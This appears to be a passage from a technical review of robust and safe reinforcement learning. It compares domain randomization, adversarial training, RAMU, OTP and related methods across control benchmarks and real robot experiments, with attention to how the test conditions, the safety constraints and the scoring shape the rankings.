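Domain randomization does well on reward but less well on safety. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) compared several methods on five tasks. Policies trained with domain randomization earned 14 percent more reward than policies without robust training, the largest gain of any method. But they kept to the safety limit in only 76 percent of tests, compared with 82 percent for policies trained with an adversary.

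The benchmarks discussed so far score only how well a policy does its task. A return can include penalties for damage, as in the driving task of Pan and colleagues, but a policy can then make up for damage by earning more reward elsewhere. A safety limit rules out that trade. At each step the environment produces a second number, the cost, and the expected total cost J_c must not exceed a budget B:

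$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le B$$

Changed dynamics can lower the reward J_r, raise the cost, or both. A heavy torso may slow a robot down without straining its joints, while a light one may let it run so fast that its joints exceed their speed limit. The worst dynamics for reward may not be the worst for cost, so a robust method has to guard against both.

### The suite that supplies the tests

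The five tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite, which Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, their paper on the suite, lists nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use, including scarce data, delays, safety constraints and conditions the policy cannot observe. The suite implements all of them except the need to explain a policy's decisions to its operators.

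The suite lets a user delay actions, sensor readings or rewards by a chosen number of steps, and add noise or meaningless sensor values. The user can also change physical parameters, such as the length of a pole or the density of a torso, and the robustness comparisons rely on these changes.

The safety constraints are yes-or-no conditions that the simulator checks at every step. For a pole on a cart, they limit the cart's position, its acceleration, and the speed of the pole when it is nearly upright. For walking bodies, they cover joint angles, joint speeds, posture and the force on the feet. A safety coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how strict a condition is, and lower values are stricter.

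Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, to show how much each difficulty hurts performance. Both failed quickly when several mild difficulties occurred together. In the constraint experiment, the algorithms ignored the constraints and the researchers counted the violations. The suite therefore supplies tests, and its later users ran the comparisons of robust training. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, an early example, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained policies to respect constraints under perturbed dynamics.

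### Worst-case, average and randomized training

Some of the methods in the safety comparison build on an idea that researchers had already tested without safety limits. Training can prepare a policy for changed dynamics even if every episode takes place in the nominal environment, because the changes can enter through the critic. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) added this idea to MPO, a base algorithm with a critic, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*.

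A critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Mankowitz and colleagues computed three possible next states for every step, one from each of three simulators with, for example, different pole lengths. They then used either the lowest or the average of the three estimates:

$$y_{\text{worst}}=r+\gamma\min_{i}Q(s'_i,a'_i),\qquad y_{\text{average}}=r+\gamma\,\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}Q(s'_i,a'_i)$$

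Here s′_i is the next state in simulator i, and a′_i is the policy's action in that state. The minimum can come from a different simulator at each step, so the worst-case version trains the policy against a dynamic adversary.

The researchers trained each version five times on nine tasks, for 30,000 episodes per run, and tested it on three dynamics not used in training. Worst-case training beat plain MPO on all nine tasks. Average training beat plain MPO on every task except the half-cheetah, but did not beat worst-case training. Extra data could not explain the gain on the two tasks where the researchers checked, because plain MPO did no better with three times as many episodes, and sometimes did worse.

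Mankowitz and colleagues also tried domain randomization with the same three simulators on the same two tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. Worst-case and average training did much better than randomization, although the paper shows this only in bar charts. They explain that randomization only adds more varied data, while their methods train against an adversary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because average training and randomization both average over the same three simulators. Randomization runs whole episodes in each simulator, whereas average training averages the three outcomes at every step. The paper does not establish why this difference should matter so much.

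The design of the test also favoured worst-case training. The nominal environment was always the mildest of the three training conditions, and the test conditions became steadily more extreme. In one pendulum experiment, the original training arms were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long, while the test arms were at least 1.5 metres long. If the longest training arm is also the hardest, worst-case training concentrates on the condition closest to the test, while randomization uses that condition in only a third of its episodes. Randomization over a wide, continuous range, as in the experiments of Zouitine and colleagues, would have been a stronger baseline.

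### Altered next states from a single environment

The method of Mankowitz and colleagues needs simulators that can all continue from the same state. Queeney and Benosman removed this requirement in RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), which creates the alternative next states by arithmetic. If the body moved from state s to state s′ in the training environment, an altered next state is

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x)$$

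The program draws x separately for each coordinate of the state, uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2 in the main experiments. If a joint turned from 30 to 40 degrees, the altered angle lies between 38 and 42 degrees. Each recorded step yields five altered next states, and each gives one estimate of future reward and one of future cost.

RAMU sorts the five reward estimates from lowest to highest and the five cost estimates from highest to lowest, so that the worst comes first in both lists. It then takes a weighted average of each list. The i-th of n estimates receives the weight

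$$w_i=g\!\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)-g\!\left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)$$

The function g expresses the attitude to risk. For the ordinary mean it is g(u) = u, and for CVaR at level α it is the smaller of u/α and 1. The main experiments use the Wang transform, a formula from insurance pricing:

$$g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For five estimates, these formulas give the following weights in percent:

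| Risk measure | Worst | Second | Third | Fourth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wang transform, 0.75 | 46 | 23 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Wang transform gives more weight to bad outcomes but still counts the good ones, whereas CVaR ignores the good ones. RAMU can use CVaR, but Queeney and Benosman report results only for the Wang transform and the mean, so their experiments are evidence about a method closely related to CVaR training.

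They also prove that RAMU is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem, in which an imagined opponent changes the probability of each version of the dynamics. The risk measure limits how far the opponent can change these probabilities, as α does in CVaR. The opponent can choose different weights for each state and action, and can use one set to lower the reward and another to raise the cost. A policy that solves the RAMU problem stays within the budget even under the worst reweighting allowed. Training needs no second player, because sorting and weighting the estimates gives the opponent's best choice.

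The guarantee covers only dynamics that the random changes can represent, which may not include a longer torso. For example, if a coordinate does not move during a step, no value of x can make it move.

A companion study, *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023), replaced the random changes with deliberate ones. Its method, OTP, trains two small networks to choose x, one to lower the estimated future reward and the other to raise the estimated future cost. The typical change per coordinate is limited to 2 percent.

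OTP's name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one probability distribution into another at the lowest cost. Its uncertainty set contains all dynamics whose next states are within a limited transport cost of the observed ones. Queeney and colleagues prove that searching this set for the worst dynamics gives the same result as searching for the worst shifts of the observed next states. OTP thus has an adversary, but it alters only the critics' learning targets and never disturbs the simulated body. OTP's guarantee is stricter than RAMU's because it concerns the worst dynamics in the set, not the worst weighting over many dynamics.

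### Five tasks, two scores

Both studies use the same five tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged body. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step has a safety cost of 0 or 1. The cost budget is 100, so a policy can count as safe even if it breaks the constraint on a tenth of all steps.

| Body | A step costs 1 if | Parameter varied in tests | Test range | Range for randomization |
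|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | the cart leaves its permitted stretch | pole length | 0.75–1.25 | 0.875–1.125 |
| Walker | a joint moves too fast | torso length | 0.10–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Quadruped | a joint bends too far | torso density | 500–1,500 | 750–1,250 |

The nominal value is in the middle of each test range. A second version of domain randomization varied the wrong parameter (pole mass for the cart and ground friction for the other two bodies), which shows how randomization performs when the designer misjudges what will change.

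The adversary came from PR-MDP, in which an adversary occasionally replaces the policy's action. Here the researchers trained it to raise the safety cost instead of lowering the reward. It replaced the action on 5 percent of steps in the first study, and the second study added a version that did so on 10 percent, the default used by Tessler and colleagues.

All methods used MPO inside CRPO, a procedure for learning under a safety limit. Before each update, CRPO estimates the policy's current safety cost. If that cost is within the limit, CRPO updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to reduce the cost. The researchers trained each method five times per task, for a million steps each time, and ran every finished policy for ten episodes in each test environment.

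The table combines the results of the two studies. Reward and cost are averages relative to plain safe training, which is CRPO in the nominal environment with no robust method.

| Method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost | Extra access during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| Randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | many simulators |
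| RAMU with the mean | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 | none |
| Randomization | 76% | **1.14** | 0.72 | many simulators |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | none |
| Adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | adversary |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | none |
| Adversary, 10% of steps | **88%** | 0.95 | **0.28** | adversary |

Randomization's high reward and middling safety fit its objective, which averages both reward and cost over simulators. Suppose a policy has costs of 40, 80, 120 and 160 at four equally likely torso lengths. The average is exactly 100, so the policy meets the budget in training, but it exceeds the budget at two of the four lengths in testing. Extrapolation also contributed, because randomization covered only the middle half of each test range, and on the two running tasks its policies did not reliably stay within budget outside that half.

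Most of RAMU's safety gain came from the altered next states, and the rest from its risk aversion. With the ordinary mean, it raised the share of safe tests from 51 to 74 percent. Replacing the mean with the Wang transform added another 6 points. RAMU with the mean was nearly as safe as domain randomization, even though it trained in one environment and used no information about which parameter would change. But it earned less reward than domain randomization.

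The adversary's results depended on the body. Policies trained with the adversary had safety costs close to zero on both quadruped tasks, but RAMU and OTP stayed within the safety budget more often on the other three tasks. Walking and running use the same body, so RAMU's lead on three of the five tasks covers two of the three bodies.

More frequent interventions made policies trained against the adversary safer but lowered their reward. At a 10 percent intervention rate, adversarial training was the only robust method to earn less reward than plain safe training. OTP was about as safe and earned more. In paired t-tests, OTP's safety did not differ significantly from that of adversarial training at 10 percent, but OTP was significantly safer than every other method in the second study. The tests also showed that domain randomization earned significantly more reward than OTP.

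### How much depends on the safety procedure?

CRPO goes back to maximizing reward as soon as the cost is low enough, so it doesn't train a policy to stay far below the budget. A policy whose cost is close to the budget in the nominal environment can exceed it after a small change in dynamics, which may explain why plain safe training failed almost half the tests. The robust methods overestimate the cost in various ways, which leaves a margin.

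A designer could also create a margin by training with a smaller budget, say 50 instead of 100. Neither study includes this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from modeling changed dynamics and how much from general caution. RAMU's and OTP's gains in reward suggest that more than caution is involved, since a smaller budget alone would probably lower reward in the nominal environment.

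Queeney and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward and raises the weight while the policy is over its safety budget. With this method, the share of tests within budget rose from 51 to 62 percent for plain safe training and from 87 to 92 percent for OTP. The 11-point rise for plain training is larger than the gap between randomization and RAMU, or between RAMU and OTP. The researchers did not rerun the other robust methods this way, so their ranking under the Lagrangian method is unknown.

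The improvement came with more safety violations during training. The Lagrangian method adjusts its safety penalty slowly, which gives the policy time to break the constraint. Plain safe training stayed within the safety limit 97 percent of the time with CRPO and 85 percent with the Lagrangian method. For OTP, the figures were 98 and 91 percent.

### Unequal access to simulators

The methods started with different resources. Domain randomization collected its episodes from many simulators, and its designers knew which parameter the tests would vary. That knowledge helped a great deal. When they randomized the wrong parameter, the method was only 4 points safer than plain training, and on the pole task it broke the budget more often. Adversarial training used one environment, but its adversary interfered with the episodes. On the quadruped tasks, it had the highest training costs of all the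 methods, although its finished policies had almost no violations. RAMU and OTP used ordinary episodes from one environment, and OTP had the lowest training costs.

These differences matter most when training on a physical robot, because designers cannot change the density of its torso between episodes and would not want an adversary to steer it into danger. RAMU and OTP avoid both problems, but the studies tested them only in simulation, with the equivalent of 1,000 full episodes per training run.

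A designer with a good simulator has little reason to mark randomization down for using it. A fairer test would then let every method use the same range of simulators. For example, RAMU's risk measure could weight costs from simulators with different torso lengths, which would combine randomization over a known parameter with RAMU's risk aversion. Randomization could also train on the full test range, so that it wouldn't have to extrapolate and the most extreme bodies would count towards the average cost that has to fit the budget. The studies include neither variant.

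Queeney and his co-authors were also testing their own methods. For RAMU, they tried four sizes of random change on the two running tasks and evaluated the results in the perturbed test environments. Larger changes made the policies safer but lowered their reward, so the researchers chose a size that gave good safety with little loss of reward. They gave domain randomization one range for the right parameter and one for the wrong parameter, without a comparable search for the best width. The second study has the same lead author and design as the first and reports identical scores for the methods tested in both, so it is not an independent check.

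## What happens when the test disturbance is not the one trained for?

Training against one kind of disturbance can protect a policy against others, but it is hard to predict which ones. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, domain randomization over gravity, body shape and motor strength gave the best results under changed dynamics. It also did best under delays, which were not part of its training. ATLA-SA, a method that trains policies against false sensor readings, did best under false readings and also when the policy's actions were disturbed. But under several disturbances at once, its score fell by more than half.

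### Disturbing every part of the control loop

Most of the comparisons so far changed a body's physical parameters. A real robot may also have a faulty sensor or a slow processor, and its designer rarely knows which problem it will meet. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, present a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that can disturb a policy at several points:

- Observation: the policy receives altered sensor readings or an altered reward.
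- Action: the body executes something other than the policy's command.
- Environment: the body's own dynamics change, or its surroundings do, as when wind rises or a table stands further away.

The disturbance can be random or chosen by an adversary, and it can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals. It can also be present throughout training or appear only in the test. When random noise disturbed the observations or actions of a PPO policy on the half-cheetah, the policy's return fell as the noise grew, and it fell most when the policy had trained without noise.

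Gu and colleagues also tested four methods designed for robustness. OMPO, which is meant for changing dynamics, controlled an ant in varying wind while gravity swung between normal and double strength. It did much worse than under constant conditions. RSC, ATLA and DBC had to open a door or lift an object while two properties of the scene, such as the object's position and colour, changed together. RSC, which trains policies to ignore such coincidences, was more robust than ATLA and DBC.

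Two related methods with safety limits, CRPO and PCRPO, controlled the walker while noise disturbed its actions or the safety cost reported to the policy. The performance of CRPO, which Queeney and Benosman used, deteriorated quickly. PCRPO performed better with the noise than without it, so some disturbance in training may have benefits besides robustness.

In another experiment, a large language model falsified the ant's sensor readings, which lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise from the same range did. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps.

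These experiments do not rank the robust methods, because OMPO faced different tests from the other three. Neither domain randomization nor RARL took part.

### How RobustRLlib compares the methods

Chen and colleagues compared far more methods on the same tests. RobustRLlib contains 17 robust methods, two of them with safety limits, and six standard ones. Domain randomization and RARL each appear twice among the 17, with different base algorithms. The benchmark has 273 test configurations: 220 in a main grid, 44 that compare kinds of disturbance, and 9 for compound disturbances. It also has separate tests on simulated robots.

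The main grid compares 14 robust methods with the six standard ones. Eight of the 14 are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset of about a million recorded steps and never run the simulator. The other six learn by trial and error:

| Method | Base algorithm | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| DR-SAC | SAC | physical parameters, redrawn each episode |
| RARL-PPO | PPO | forces on the body, chosen by an adversary |
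| RARL-TRPO | TRPO | forces on the body, chosen by an adversary |
| ATLA | PPO | sensor readings, falsified by an adversary |
| ATLA-SA | PPO with memory | sensor readings, plus a penalty for abrupt reactions |
| RSC-SAC | SAC | recorded experience, rewritten to break coincidences |

ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries) works much like RARL, but its adversary adds a small error to every sensor reading at each step rather than acting on the body.

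ATLA-SA makes two additions. One is a memory of the last 100 steps, from which the policy can work out that its readings are consistently off. The other is a penalty on policies that react very differently to similar readings:

$$w\,\max_{\hat s\,\in\,B_{\varepsilon}(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here s is the true reading, and B_ε(s) contains all readings within distance ε of s. D measures how much the policy's choice of actions changes between the true reading and a nearby one, and w is the penalty's weight, set to 0.3 on the hopper. The program searches for the nearby reading that changes the policy's behaviour most and penalises that change.

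Chen and colleagues trained each method five times per task. They then froze the policy and ran it for 20 episodes in each test configuration. To compare tasks, they converted the mean return R̄ into a score:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker, R_min is the published return of a policy that acts at random, and R_max is the published return of an expert policy. One point equals about 33 units of return on the hopper, 46 on the walker and 124 on the half-cheetah. Because these reference values are fixed, a weak result from one method cannot widen the scale used to score the others, which could happen in RRLS.

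### How much the robust methods gained

The tests in the main grid are grouped into four levels by their distance from the default. The robust methods as a group led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the strongest. The lead roughly halved in points, but it may have shrunk less relative to their scores, because both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew.

The levels are only a rough guide to difficulty. For the three walking and running bodies, they correspond to changes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in either direction. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the four levels set motor strength to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2 times the default. Doubling the strength counts as the most extreme change, although cutting it to a tenth may well make the task harder.

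The lead over the standard methods also comes partly from the robust method and partly from the strength of its base algorithm. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compare each method with its own base algorithm where they can. The table gives the gains over the base algorithm in points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Kind of method | Methods compared with their base | Gain over own base | Gain over all standard methods |
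|---|---|---|---|
| Online, randomization and RARL | 2 | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Online, ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC | 3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 1 | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, generated future states | 3 | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |

The methods that generate future states gained the most over the standard group, but most of that gain comes from IQL, their shared base algorithm. They gained 2.5 points over IQL alone, and the interval includes zero. The online methods gained more over their own base algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because fixed datasets cover too few of the test conditions.

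The 6.6-point gain is an average over domain randomization and RARL, so it does not show which contributed more. It apparently combines DR-SAC's gain over SAC with RARL-PPO's gain over PPO, since plain TRPO is not among the six standard methods.

The similarity between the first two rows is more surprising. Of the 220 configurations in the main grid, 212 change the dynamics, 8 disturb the policy's actions, and none falsifies a sensor reading. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained only on false readings, yet their group gained almost as much as the group trained on changed physics or forces, and the two intervals overlap widely. Part of that gain may come from longer training, because both ATLA methods trained for more than twice as many steps as plain PPO. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs on these tasks, so a different choice of tasks could change the order.

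### Did the training match the test?

Domain randomization varied the same quantities in training as the main grid does in testing, but over a narrower range. On the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker, DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their defaults, while the main grid changes them by up to 40 percent. Its mildest tests are therefore at the edge of the training range, and all the others are outside it.

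The mismatch is just as large on two other tasks. On the reaching task, DR-SAC trained with body shape and motor strength within 10 percent of their defaults, but the smallest change in the test is 20 percent. In a maze where the policy steers a ball, DR-SAC trained with up to 7.5 newtons of friction and was tested with 10 to 40 newtons. Of the 92 online test configurations across these five tasks, 70 lie outside DR-SAC's training range, 18 lie at its edge, and 4 are attacks on the policy's actions.

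The main grid therefore measures how well narrow randomization extrapolates. In RRLS, the randomized policies trained on the full test range and had the best average scores on all five bodies. DR-SAC's scores in RobustRLlib don't show how it would have done with a range of 0.6 to 1.4. A wider range might have raised its scores at the strongest level and lowered them near the default, as it does for policies that must cover very different bodies with one response.

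RARL faced a different mismatch because it trained against pushes, and the online part of the main grid contains none. Its adversary could push the hopper's foot, the walker's feet, or the half-cheetah's torso and feet with a force of up to 5 newtons. The closest test is probably friction in the maze, which resists the ball's motion like an opposing force. RARL had trained in the maze with forces of up to 10 newtons, equal to the mildest friction in the test. Otherwise, RARL's score depends on whether practice against pushes carries over to altered gravity, body shape and motor strength, as Pinto and colleagues had hoped.

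RARL also needed more adjustment from task to task. On a car-racing task, RARL-TRPO trained for 300,000 steps before its adversary became active. After that, the policy trained for five blocks for every block of adversary training. Pan and colleagues had also introduced their adversary late.

### Why a mean score cannot test the worst case

RobustRLlib averages scores over the settings of each physical quantity, then over the quantities in each task, and finally over tasks. This suits domain randomization, which maximises a mean. RARL targets bad outcomes, which barely change the score. Suppose a policy scores 80 in every online test except one, the hopper under gravity 1.4 times the default, where it scores 0. With eight gravity settings, its hopper gravity score falls from 80 to 70. The hopper score, an average over three quantities, falls to about 76.7. The overall average, taken over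 six tasks, falls by little more than half a point.

A worst-case score could be calculated from the same results. Each of the three walking and running bodies has 24 online configurations, and the lowest of the 24 scores would show whether adversarial training raised the minimum, which can't be determined from the published group averages.

A pass-or-fail test can give a very different picture of domain randomization. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controllers written by coding agents, also tested policies trained with SAC and domain randomization. To pass the robustness test on the hopper, a policy had to stay upright and travel 3 metres in at least 90 percent of runs under each of four physical changes. The randomized hopper policy failed that test and every other test, whether it had trained for one million steps or two. On the walker, the randomized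 policy passed the robustness test, while a TD3 policy trained on nominal dynamics failed because it fell when the motors were 20 percent weaker.

Wei and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the hopper failure may be due to chance. But even with the method that has the best average score, a robot can fall too often under one particular change, and anyone deploying the robot would want to know that.

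### Which method handles which disturbance?

Chen and colleagues tested both online and offline methods on the hopper in the same 22 ways to separate kinds of disturbance. Two of the tests disturb the reward during training, and the other 20 disturb the trained policy. The table shows which online method did best under each kind.

| Kind | Tests on the hopper | Best online method |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | three kinds of random noise, and two deliberate attacks of size 0.02 and 0.05 | ATLA-SA |
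| Action | two kinds of random noise, a constant offset, and two attacks that oppose the command | ATLA-SA |
| Dynamics | motors at 0.8 strength, weakening to 0.8, or cycling from 0.8 to 1.2; a 60-newton push; random changes of state | DR-SAC |
| Latency | readings up to 16 milliseconds late, or actions up to 8 milliseconds late | DR-SAC |

Two of these results are expected given how the methods were trained. ATLA-SA was trained against false readings, and DR-SAC was trained with randomized motor strength, which three of the five dynamics tests change in the hopper. DR-SAC's transfer still went somewhat beyond its training, because two of the tests change motor strength during an episode, while in training it stayed fixed for each episode at a value between 0.9 and 1.1.

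The other two results are harder to explain, because DR-SAC never trained with delays and ATLA-SA never trained with disturbed actions. ATLA-SA's penalty on abrupt reactions may explain its result. A disturbed action leaves the body in a slightly different state than intended, and a policy that reacts similarly to similar states is less likely to overcorrect. ATLA-SA's memory may also help, as memory did for the robot arm that Peng and colleagues trained. Separating the two explanations would require testing ATLA-SA without memory, since plain ATLA lacks both the penalty and the memory.

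DR-SAC's leads may come partly from SAC, its base algorithm. In the benchmark, methods that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally scored higher on walking and running than methods that learn only from fresh experience, such as PPO. The order reversed in the maze and in car racing. RARL ran only on PPO and TRPO, so comparing it with DR-SAC on the hopper changes both the robust method and the base algorithm. Chen and colleagues also built a PPO version of domain randomization, which would have removed the difference in base algorithm, but they used it only on the robot tasks.

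The single push test is poorly suited to measuring RARL's strengths. In training, RARL's adversary pushed the hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, while the test applies 60 newtons to the torso for 12 steps at a time. ATLA-SA's test was gentler than its training, where errors in its normalised readings reached 0.075, compared with 0.02 and 0.05 in the test's two deliberate attacks. If both sets of figures use the same scale, ATLA-SA was tested within the range it trained on, while RARL and DR-SAC were tested outside theirs.

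All 20 disturbances applied to trained policies were tested on the same simulated body. The top performers in the table might change on another body, as they did in the tests by Vinitsky and colleagues.

### Several disturbances at once

Because real robots usually have more than one problem at a time, Chen and colleagues combined disturbances on two tasks. They used ATLA-SA and RORL, which they considered the strongest online and offline methods overall, respectively. RORL trains on recorded data and, like ATLA-SA, encourages a policy to react similarly to similar readings.

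The hopper's disturbances come from the training of OmniH2O, a system for controlling a humanoid robot remotely. Friction varied from 0.38 to 1.06 times the default, and mass and motor strength varied by up to about a fifth. A force of 119 newtons pushed the torso every 625 steps. Noise disturbed the motors, and actions arrived one or two steps late.

In the other task, an arm pushes an object to a target. Chen and colleagues based the disturbances on those of Peng and colleagues but made them much larger. They varied the mass of each arm part between 0.03 and 32 times its default. The ranges for mass and joint damping are both 2.5 times as wide as the originals on a logarithmic scale. They also added sensor noise, varied the time between actions and moved the target by 25 centimetres.

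Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. For the hopper, the next most harmful disturbance was delay, which alone lowered its score by about two thirds because a late correction can make a balancing body fall. For the arm, it was moving the target, which lowered the score by about a quarter. All the disturbances together did more harm than any one alone, and both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

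We can learn little about domain randomization from the hopper result. Dynamics and delay caused the hopper's largest losses, and DR-SAC had been the best online method under both, but the compound test used ATLA-SA. The result also doesn't show how well any policy could have done. An arm at 32 times its default weight may be impossible to control with weak motors, as in the examples by Lanier and colleagues where no policy can succeed. A policy trained on the combined disturbances would give a reference value for what is achievable.

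The damage a disturbance does also has little to do with how large it looks. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest setting, the model kept 95 percent of its normal performance under changed gravity but 33 percent with blurred images. The blur altered the images by only 13 percent, while a change in brightness altered them seven times as much and did almost no harm. The experiment covers a single model without any of the robust training methods, so it shows which disturbances such a model needs protection from, but not which method would provide it.

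### Opening a drawer and walking with delays

The robot tasks remove the difference in base algorithm because all five methods (plain PPO, DR-PPO, ATLA-PPO, RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO) use PPO. Within each task, they also receive the same number of training interactions. RAMU and SPiDR have a safety limit, and SPiDR also trains on randomized dynamics. RAMU is the only method in the benchmark related to CVaR training, and it appears only on these tasks, so the main grid doesn't test that approach. Each robot result comes from three training runs, with 128 episodes per test condition.

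In the drawer task, a robot arm has to pull a drawer open more than 30 centimetres. DR-PPO trained with varied friction, cabinet mass, arm control settings, drawer damping and delays of up to two steps. Each of the 14 tests moved one of these quantities outside its training range. For example, the cabinet's mass was 0.8 to 1.2 times the default in training, but 0.6 or 1.4 times the default in the tests.

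DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO each opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of the test episodes, so randomization extrapolated very well on the task itself. But a second measure tracked strain on the arm. It penalized movements that reached the arm's joint limits and allowed a total penalty of at most 20 per episode. SPiDR-PPO met that requirement in 84 percent of episodes and DR-PPO in none.

DR-PPO was not trained to avoid that cost, since only the two safe methods had a limit on it. Its score of 0 percent probably means that it opens the drawer in a way that strains the joints, perhaps even under default conditions. The score is weak evidence that randomization fails to keep a policy safe when dynamics change. In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, the randomized policies trained with a safety limit and stayed within the budget in most tests. Testing DR-PPO with a cost limit would show how much of SPiDR's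 advantage comes from the limit and how much from its extra caution about uncertain outcomes.

The humanoid task used a simulated Unitree G1. The performance score was the average return in five conditions outside the reference training ranges: very low friction, heavier limbs, a displaced centre of mass, noisier motors and a delay of 80 milliseconds. A separate test measured how often the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds when its actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

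The two policies with the highest performance scores survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delays. SPiDR-PPO had the highest return and survival rate under the delays. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the safe methods, especially SPiDR, did well on both measures in both tasks.

It is unclear how much DR-PPO trained with delays on the humanoid. The benchmark's table of training ranges includes delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, but DR-PPO's own settings for this robot list only noisy readings and pushes. If that list is complete, the survival test compares a policy trained without delays to others that may have trained on most of the range.

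Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that such practice matters. On a different simulated humanoid, a SAC policy trained on nominal dynamics succeeded in only 5 percent of runs with sensor noise and delay. A policy trained on varied physics, pushes, noise and delay succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs in one test condition, just short of the 90 percent requirement. With 100-newton pushes, it succeeded in 95 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for the nominal policy. But under noise and delay, it walked at only 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second.

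## Do the rankings from simulation hold on real robots?

Rankings from simulation have mostly held on real robots when the simulated tests changed the dynamics. Scores from a policy's own training simulator predict hardware performance poorly. The size of a lead can also differ between simulation and hardware. In the humanoid study by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, adversarial training led randomization by 3 points under random disturbances in simulation and by 26 points on the real robot. The hardware studies cover only a few pairs of methods, and none compares domain randomization, adversarial training and CVaR training on the same robot.

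### Random forces or random dynamics?

Pinto and colleagues trained policies against forces applied by a learned adversary but did not test whether random forces would work as well. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) tested random forces on a Sawyer robot arm but did not include a learned adversary. The three tasks were reaching a point above a table, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a cardboard plate so that a puck slid to a target.

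The first group of policies trained with fixed dynamics. The second used domain randomization, which redrew up to 67 parameters at the start of each episode. The third used random force injection, which kept the dynamics fixed but applied new random forces to the simulated joints and objects at every step. The fourth added sensor noise and delays to the random forces. All four used TD3 and the same network design. The table gives success rates in percent for policies without memory.

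| Training | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real | Sliding, simulated | Sliding, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dynamics | 100 | 19 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 0 |
| Randomization | 99 | 62 | 55 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Random forces | 100 | **86** | 100 | **81** | 78 | **14** |
| Random forces, noise and delay | 99 | 71 | 64 | 38 | 56 | 0 |

Each real-robot success rate comes from 21 trials for reaching and pushing and seven for sliding, so the 14 percent for sliding is a single success.

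Policies trained with fixed dynamics scored perfectly in simulation but had the lowest success rates on the arm. On pushing, the other three policies ranked in the same order in both settings. But the simulated scores are not directly comparable, because each policy was tested under the conditions it had trained on. The randomization policy scored 55 percent, so it had not fully learned to push even under those conditions, which probably explains part of its poor result on the arm.

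Randomization also received more tuning. Valassakis and colleagues spent several days on its ranges and could adjust them up to twice after seeing the trained policies perform. They tuned random forces in a few hours, without such adjustments, since the method required only 7 to 13 settings. They found no clear winner across all their measures but concluded that random forces did at least as well as randomization when tuning time was limited.

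This is surprising because Vinitsky and colleagues, in their crosswind argument, expected forces that change at every step to cancel out. One possible explanation is that forces can cancel out on average and still push the simulated arm into a wider variety of states. Valassakis and colleagues intended this effect, so that training would include the states the real arm was likely to reach.

In the sliding task, the policy trained with domain randomization never reached the target but never dropped the puck, while the policy trained with random forces dropped it in four of seven trials. Randomization was the more cautious method here, although it had been less safe than several other methods in Queeney and Benosman's simulated tests.

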